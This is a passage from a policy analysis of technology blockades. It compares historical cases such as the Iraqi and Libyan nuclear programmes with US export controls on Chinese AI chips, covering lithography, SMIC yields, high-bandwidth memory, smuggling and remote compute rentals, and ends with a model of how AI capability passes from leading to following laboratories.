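Iraq began its secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. It spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade, but by the Gulf War of 1991 it had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none enriched enough for a bomb. Hymans attributes this failure to leaders who distrusted and bullied their scientists, and to dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, the government ordered a rush to make one bomb from highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied years earlier, but that effort also made almost no progress.

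Libya tried to buy the nuclear technology it could not develop. In the late 1990s it ordered a complete set of equipment for a uranium enrichment plant from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who also supplied blueprints for a bomb. When Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

Hymans doubts that lack of money explains these failures, because the countries that succeeded started out poorer on average than those that failed. He also gives little credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, because its inspections and the related export bans were weak until the early 1990s. But he probably underrates the effect of denying countries technology. In the 1970s American pressure ended French sales of plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Hymans lists South Korea's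 programme as a failure, but it is poor evidence of bad management because the government dropped it under pressure from its main ally.

### How quickly technologies spread without a blockade

A technology's late arrival does not show that a blockade worked, because most technologies reach most countries late anyway. In a 2010 paper in the American Economic Review, economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, a trend that began long before the computer age.

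The 45-year figure is too pessimistic for a country such as China. It includes many poor countries with little use for a new technology or little money to buy it. It also counts from invention, which may come years before even the leading country uses the technology widely.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at much closer rivals, estimating how long the second country took to follow the first in six technologies of military or symbolic importance. The lag was about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four for launching a satellite, one for launching a person into space, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The median lag was 20 months.

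These lags mostly show how far apart two parallel programmes finished. The United States was already preparing a satellite when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so the four months between the two launches do not measure how long it took to respond. Countries outside the race took far longer. China, for example, first put a person into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. The figures also depend on what counts as a success. The 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb is measured to the Soviet two-stage bomb of November 1955, but counting the simpler Soviet device of August 1953 would cut it to nine months.

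### The cases side by side

The table below lists 17 cases from this section and earlier ones. If a technology was never on offer, the date of denial is the year the follower's main programme began or the leader's version entered service. A nuclear weapon counts as in service once the country could strike its main rival with it.

| Technology and country | Denied | First specimen | Volume or regular service | Main route |
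|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-spun cotton, France | 1806 | earlier | 1812 | protected home industry |
| Nitrates, Germany | 1914 | earlier | 1915 | chemical substitute |
| Petrol from coal, Germany | 1939 | earlier | 1944 | chemical substitute |
| Rubber, United States | 1941 | earlier | 1944 | chemical substitute |
| Nuclear weapons, Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1956 | state programme, espionage |
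| Nuclear weapons, Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 1956 | state programme |
| Nuclear weapons, China | 1959 | 1964 | 1981 | state programme, earlier Soviet help |
| IBM-type mainframes, Soviet Union | 1965 | about 1972 | about 1972 | copying |
| Nuclear weapons, Libya | 1970 | never | never | purchase |
| Nuclear weapons, Iraq | 1982 | never | never | state programme, purchase |
| Supercomputer, India | 1987 | 1991 | 1991 | new design with imported chips |
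| Cryogenic rocket engine, India | 1993 | 2000 | 2014 | state programme |
| Communications satellites, China | 1999 | 2007 | 2007 | European supplier |
| Stealth fighter, China | 2005 | 2011 | 2017 | state programme, espionage |
| Engine to match the F-22's, China | 2005 | 2023 | not clearly by 2026 | state programme |
| Supercomputer processors, China | 2015 | earlier | 2016 | state programme |
| Chips for weapons, Russia | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | middlemen |

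The median time from denial to volume or regular service is eight years, and the range is from less than a year to never. The median counts the two failures and the Chinese engine as taking longer than any completed case. An average could not include them, because they have no completion time.

The median depends on which cases are included. Without those three unfinished cases, it falls to six and a half years. Adding the four other nuclear programmes that Hymans counts as abandoned (South Korea's, Yugoslavia's, Brazil's and Syria's) raises it to 11 years.

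The result depends even more on what counts as catching up. The median time to a first example is five years, counting zero for countries that already had one. If the follower has to match the best in the world, the median is "never", because at most six of the 17 cases qualify: Germany's nitrates, America's rubber, China's supercomputers, the Soviet nuclear arsenal by the 1970s, and the satellites and chips that China and Russia bought.

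The clearest pattern is that countries developed substitutes faster when they already had a working version of their own at the start of the blockade. In the five cases where they did, the median time to volume production or regular service was three years. In the 11 cases where they had none, leaving out Russia's continued imports, the median was 12 years. These groups are small, and the technologies in the second were generally harder. But the difference makes sense, because Germany in 1914 had to expand a process it already ran, while India in 1993 had to learn how to build an engine.

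### Three limits on what the record can prove

Blockades look weaker than they are because people remember successful attempts to get around them better than failed ones. Governments also celebrate successful rocket launches while hiding programmes that stall, so historians can count only the failures they know about. International inspectors, for example, did not discover the scale of Iraq's weapons programme until after the Gulf War.

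The record also leaves out countries that never seriously tried. Hymans excludes Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan because they explored building a bomb but never fully committed to it. If difficulty getting materials or equipment helped deter any of them, denial succeeded there without producing a failed programme to count.

The delay a blockade causes is the time the follower took minus the time it would have taken without the blockade. The second figure is always an estimate, because nobody can observe it. Suppose China takes 20 years to develop a fighter engine under an embargo. The embargo delayed the engine by three years if China would have needed 17 with normal access to foreign suppliers, or by 12 years if it would have needed eight. The engine enters service on the same date in both cases, so that date doesn't show how long the delay was.

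Juhász's study of French cotton comes closest to solving this problem, because some parts of France received much more protection than others under the same government. None of the weapons programmes offers as good a comparison. Hymans warns against even asking whether Iraq would have succeeded with another ten years. The programme could have continued undisturbed only if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, which would have required a different ruler.

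A government may also have wanted only a delay. Goswami points out that some blockades aim at permanent denial, while others aim only to slow a country down until it agrees to negotiate. The controls failed to stop Libya from buying enrichment equipment. But Qaddafi still had no bomb when he agreed to give up the programme, so anything that had slowed him down helped produce the result other governments wanted.

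For this reason, Gallagher and colleagues advise policymakers to decide what a control is mainly for before choosing one. Stating that purpose publicly would also make the policy easier to judge. If officials never say how long a delay they need, supporters can call any delay a success, and critics can call the policy a failure as soon as the first example of a substitute appears.

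## China's chip industry under export controls

The United States has stated a goal for its chip controls, but the goal is too open-ended for anyone to judge whether the controls have worked. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal sets no size or end date for the lead, so officials can't check whether it has been met, as they could with a two-generation lead.

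### From Huawei to the H200

The controls began with Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs its own chips. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make Huawei's chips, so in 2020 the department extended the requirement to foreign factories that use American equipment or software. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

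The October 2022 rule applied to all of China. It restricted sales of the fastest AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. It covered an AI chip only if the chip reached set speeds for both processing data and exchanging it with other chips. So Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the links between chips and sold China the resulting A800 and H800 for about a year.

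In October 2023 the department dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 but more memory bandwidth than the H100, making it good at running trained models. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

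The Trump administration then changed direction several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump offered China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. According to Forkast, the January 2026 licensing policy caps chips at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which allows the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

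According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But by then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had withheld approval for large-scale imports. As a result, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, and several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

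The 600,000 H200s have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The Chinese government has therefore been turning away a great deal of compute, even though it badly needs more.

### Lithography

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest pattern that one exposure can print is

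h = k λ / NA

where h is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10.

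Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Washington began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and ASML has never sold one there. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of their more advanced DUV equipment, but Chinese factories had already bought many DUV machines and hurried to buy more before the rules took effect.

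A DUV machine can still make finer patterns if the factory exposes a layer more than once, a technique called multi-patterning. The factory prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, then prints the lines in between. Two passes reduce the limit from 36 nanometres to about 18. That is enough for the tightest wiring in a "7-nanometre" chip, which has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres (the "7" is the name of a generation, not a measurement). TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way. Smaller generations need three or four passes on some layers.

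Each pass must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring lines may touch. Each also adds coating, etching and cleaning, any of which can ruin a chip. If a chip has 20 fine layers and 99.5 per cent of chips survive each pass, 90 per cent survive with one pass per layer, but only 67 per cent with four. The machine must also make four times as many exposures per wafer, so the factory gets fewer wafers from equipment it cannot easily replace.

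China has begun to make its own DUV machines. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing the first Chinese-made immersion machine, the most advanced kind of DUV machine. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that such machines had gone into production for limited commercial use by July. But James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the planned output is only five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. Chinese firms are much stronger at making the machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them.

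EUV lithography is much harder. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

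The hardest part of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to reproduce has been the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Carl Zeiss, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The light source is also difficult. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up has shown a 15-watt source that is three to five years from mass production. ASML's factory machines have sources of 250 watts or more, and an exposure that takes one second at 250 watts would take about 17 seconds with the Chinese source.

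ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, but phones with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. China may well need fewer than 13 years, because it knows the method works and has hired people who helped build ASML's machines. But even if it makes a few working chips in 2028 or 2030, volume production would take longer.

### SMIC and the cost of low yields

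SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, when analysts found one in a bitcoin-mining machine. In August 2023 Huawei put a more complex SMIC chip in its Mate 60 Pro phone, which surprised many people in Washington. TSMC had started volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

SMIC has improved since then, but so has TSMC. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin series, fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's advantage to stay at about two to one through 2030.

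SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The consultancy page ChoZan's *China AI Chips* gives a reported figure of 20 to 40 per cent for 7-nanometre production, compared with the 80 per cent or more that is normal for competitive production. This is at best a rough guide, because yield also depends on the size of the chip. If defects fall on the wafer at random, then

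Y = e^(−DA)

where Y is the yield, D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area, and A is the area of the die (a single piece of silicon). Epoch supposes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone dies work. These measure 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

This probably explains why Huawei's newer Ascend AI chips use smaller dies. The 910C, the main model of 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 square millimetres each, and SMIC is expected to make most of them. By the formula above, 18 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the smaller ones. SMIC would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer by making the smaller dies, but each finished chip contains 40 per cent less silicon.

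Analysts disagree about whether fabrication is still the main constraint. Chan called it China's primary bottleneck in the near term. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025, when it could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month. Simple arithmetic supports SemiAnalysis. About 140 dies of the smaller size fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20 per cent, 28 would work, enough for 14 two-die chips. Huawei could make 1.5 million chips a year from about 9,000 wafers a month. The same factories also make phone chips and other companies' AI chips, but there should be enough capacity for all of these.

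### High-bandwidth memory

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces that wait by stacking memory dies next to the processor, with thousands of tiny connections between them. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Chinese companies anticipated the December 2024 restriction. Epoch estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks in the few months before it took effect, and that most went to Huawei. It expects Huawei to use up its remaining stacks in 2026. The table shows Epoch's median estimate of Huawei's output for that year, by source of memory.

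| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled before 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these 1.5 million chips, accounting for more than two-fifths of the total processing power, depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot openly replace. The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products and calls it highly speculative.

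The 950PR does without HBM, so its memory delivers data at half the rate of the older 910C's. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a question, when a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Huawei puts the scarce HBM into the 950DT, which is better at generating the reply.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch projects that it will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

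### Design software

Chip-design software has been the least effective choke point so far. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a US-based division of Germany's Siemens sell most of the programs engineers use to lay out and check chips. In August 2022 the Commerce Department restricted programs for designing gate-all-around transistors, a new type that chipmakers were adopting at around 3 nanometres, but SMIC could not make chips with them anyway.

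In late May 2025 the department went much further and required licences for most sales of chip-design software to China, but it withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce. Six weeks was too short to show how well Chinese designers could manage without the software, especially since many could keep using copies they already had.

In March 2023, years after losing access to new American chip design tools, Huawei said that it and its partners had developed their own for chips of 14 nanometres and above. Five months later it was selling a 7-nanometre phone chip, so it presumably still had older foreign tools or had made more progress than it admitted.

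Huawei has a bigger problem with the software that runs on its chips. AI developers have spent years writing programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch. Export controls did not cause this problem, but they give developers a reason to help Huawei fix it by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China.

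### Chinese output against American supply

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch study, puts Huawei's total compute output in 2026 at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The study converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal about 23 million. Even at the ends of the study's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, its output is 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

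Huawei and Nvidia are each only part of their country's industry. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI processor cards in China in 2025, about half of them Huawei's, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If the other Chinese companies together match Huawei's compute in 2026, China's total would be about 8 per cent of Nvidia's. Google, Amazon and AMD add to the American total.

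An earlier forecast shows why Huawei could make far more chips than expected and still not catch up with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. It called this assumption very aggressive, but IDC and Epoch have both since put the figure at about 800,000. The Council calculated that even this output would give Huawei only 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 as Nvidia's chips improved.

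Huawei compares better on other measures. Epoch guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices the B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and many uses of AI depend more on bandwidth. Huawei's CloudMatrix system also links 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though Chan notes that such systems use more power for the same work.

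Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Epoch projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so its lead in total compute will shrink only from about 200 times to about 100 times. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, while Nvidia may be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028.

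### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies also use chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000.

One case suggests that the bottom of that range is too low. The Cipher Brief describes a ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips in 2024 and sent them through Malaysia. At about $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the ring would have moved more than 10,000 chips.

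In Huawei's largest known evasion of the controls, TSMC unknowingly made dies for its Ascend AI chips after another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that Huawei got about 2 million dies this way. By Epoch's count, Huawei's AI chips of late 2024 and 2025 needed about 1.5 million. Not every die works or ends up in a finished chip, and SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, but much of Huawei's apparent success at making AI chips without foreign help depended on TSMC.

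In January 2025 the Commerce Department told chip factories to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrows the ways they can show this, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting compute abroad. Before the rule, a company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could use them over the internet in a foreign data centre. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Such rentals leave no customs record, so nobody outside the industry has a reliable total. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule makes the controls on remote access consistent with those on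 shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

From 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China. The Indonesian deal would have been nearly eight times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

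Renting chips in foreign data centres gave Washington influence that it does not have over smuggled chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer overnight and keep records of what the customer does. Under the new rule, Washington gives up some of that influence to reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use now.

### Whether the controls backfired

Critics who say the controls have backfired may well be right in the sense that China now has a stronger chip industry than it would have had without them. But the controls have almost certainly not left China with more compute.

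Nvidia said that China usually provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue before export controls were tightened in 2023. If Chinese companies had been free to buy 20 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times what Huawei is making. Even if Huawei makes every Ascend chip because of the controls, China has lost access to far more computing power than it has gained. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output would still be less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This comparison assumes that Beijing would have let companies buy 20 per cent of Nvidia's output, which is doubtful given its treatment of the H200.

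James Lewis, who helped negotiate the arrangement that succeeded CoCom, argues for selling chips to China in *The End of Export Controls*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He says that Chinese manufacturers would rather buy American chips because Chinese ones are worse, and that withholding them only pushes China into subsidies and espionage. He recalls that in the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors, and that this made China try harder to build its own. He also says that American encryption software lost ground abroad until Washington lifted its export limits in 1999.

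The fall in Nvidia's market share supports him. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023. In the first half of 2026, it had 34 per cent and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Like French spinners under Napoleon, Chinese chipmakers gained customers they could not have won in open competition, and they can learn from those customers' complaints.

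Supporters of denial reply that China had already decided to become self-sufficient. SMIC dates from 2000, and in 2014 the government set a goal of leading every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that it was unrealistic to expect China to depend on Western technology indefinitely. James Sanders of CNAS thinks China will probably build its own AI chip industry eventually, and that the question is whether to equip China to compete with American AI companies now.

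The Chinese government had this goal before the controls. But nine years after the 2014 plan, Chinese AI companies were still buying nearly all their chips from Nvidia. The controls changed how these companies behaved, because until then they had little reason to accept a worse product for the sake of national policy. Beijing could have forced them to switch, as it is now doing with the H200, but then the government itself would have put them at a disadvantage.

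The argument that sales to China pay for American research is weaker than it was. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter were $2.4 billion, less than 5 per cent of its total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Memory shortages also limit how many chips Nvidia can make, so it can sell most of the chips that don't go to China to other buyers.

Smaller suppliers may not recover so easily. In a 2024 study, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other institutions compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with similar companies whose customers had not. The affected suppliers broke off relations with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits,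 bank borrowing and employment fell. The comparison is good evidence of harm to the suppliers, but it cannot show how much the controls harmed China or whether American technology advanced more slowly.

Lewis and Sanders disagree about selling chips to China but agree about restricting the machines that make them. Lewis says the restrictions have set China back years, and Sanders thinks enforcing them fully matters more than anything else.

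The equipment controls have gaps, however, and Huawei is planning around them. Because it cannot make its transistors much smaller, it plans to stack them in two layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with small phone chips and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, compared with only about 1 per cent of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre dies.

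Most of the machines that align and bond the layers come from European companies and are outside the controls. The Dutch supplier Besi made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Epoch finds that China can freely buy most of what it needs for two layers. The restricted tools matter most for improving yields and for building three or more layers, which Huawei probably needs to reach the density it has promised for 2031.

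## How AI capability passes from leaders to followers

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models have trailed by only months. This is partly because AI improves so fast that even a large shortage of compute causes only a short delay. Followers also learn from leaders through published research, people who change jobs and open-weight models. Some steal from leaders or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, but researchers can roughly estimate how far behind a follower would be if it had the leader's methods, less compute and no other help.

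### The delay from scarce compute alone

A follower reaches the leader's present capability once growth in its own compute and improvements in methods have made up the difference. That takes

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

where L is the lag in years, R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g is the yearly growth of the follower's compute multiplied by yearly algorithmic progress. If its compute grows 2.5 times a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, g is 2.5 × 3, or 7.5.

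With those illustrative inputs, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is about 14 months ahead, and one with 20 times is about 18 months ahead. Doubling the leader's advantage adds only four months because the follower takes that long to double its effective compute. L equals the calendar lag as long as both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows faster, R rises and the lag lengthens. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leader kept that pace and the follower's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, R would double annually.

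By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. At a g of 7.5, that lag corresponds to an R of about 3.2, but the true ratio is probably larger. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute and that countries other than China and the United States have 10 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent for the United States, five times China's share. The gap between individual companies can be much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, so it outspent the smaller of the two by more than 20 to one.

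If the true ratio is five or more, either other channels are helping followers or methods are improving faster than threefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6 times a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three to four times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80 per cent range from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and gets 16 or 60 times depending on how it combines the levels.

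The table shows the lag each estimate implies, in months, if the follower's compute grows 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly progress in methods | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 times (the illustrative figure) | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 16 times (MIRI, lower) | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 60 times (MIRI, higher) | 4 | 6 | 7 |

With tenfold algorithmic progress, a compute ratio of five to ten would explain the measured lag without other channels. But the higher estimates of progress probably already include some of their effects. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, including text generated by stronger models. MIRI's method would also count it as algorithmic progress if a follower distilled a rival's model to reach an old capability with less compute. The formula therefore cannot separate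 better methods from capability copied from other models.

### Cheaper old capabilities and better new ones

Falling training costs help the leader as well as the follower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that training a model to a given capability costs less each year, so more people can afford to do it. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. This most visibly benefits the developer with the largest budget, because that developer reaches new capabilities first.

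Suppose a capability takes $500 million of compute to train today and the cost falls fourfold a year. A leader with $1 billion can afford it now. A follower with $100 million can afford it after about 14 months, and a university with $1 million after about four and a half years. By the time the follower can afford it, the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $5 billion at the start.

The follower can close the gap completely only where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a developer with more compute has had little to gain since. Pilz and colleagues conclude from the same model that the largest developers will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, so governments have until the cost falls to prepare defences.

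The model assumes at first that everyone benefits equally from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that developers with more compute have benefited much more. The researchers measured a method's value by how many times more compute the older method would need to reach the same result. When they removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time, most were worth less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured total gain was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate values, including that of the switch to the modern design.

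That was far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) had estimated between 2012 and 2023. The MIT-led team then trained models of several sizes using both the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at modest performance to 29 times at a higher level, and the researchers extrapolated it to 352 times at the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of a total gain of 3,360 times. For a model trained with about a millionth of the 2023 amount of compute, the total gain could be as low as 20 times.

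The extrapolation is a weak point because the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. Ho and colleagues had considered whether gains depended on scale and judged the effect negligible. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than greater scale does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed them because they expected more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that work at small scale, much as Lancashire's inventors turned to Indian cotton when the American supply failed.

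How much the gains from better methods depend on scale matters most for a follower whose compute stops growing. Suppose export controls freeze its compute when the leader has ten times as much. If the follower's methods still improve threefold a year, it reaches the leader's present level in 25 months. If they improve only 1.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach found at fixed model size and data, it needs almost five years. In that case, a chip blockade would also slow the follower's progress in methods, even if every paper remained free to read.

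### Papers and people

Today's followers learned their basic methods from published research. Google researchers described the Transformer openly in 2017, and OpenAI and Google published the early work on how performance improves with compute. Companies have since become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

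A follower can still learn a lot from a product released without a detailed paper, because the product proves that an approach works. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and several laboratories produced their own within months. Soviet bomb designers had a similar advantage after Hiroshima because they knew that an atomic bomb could be built.

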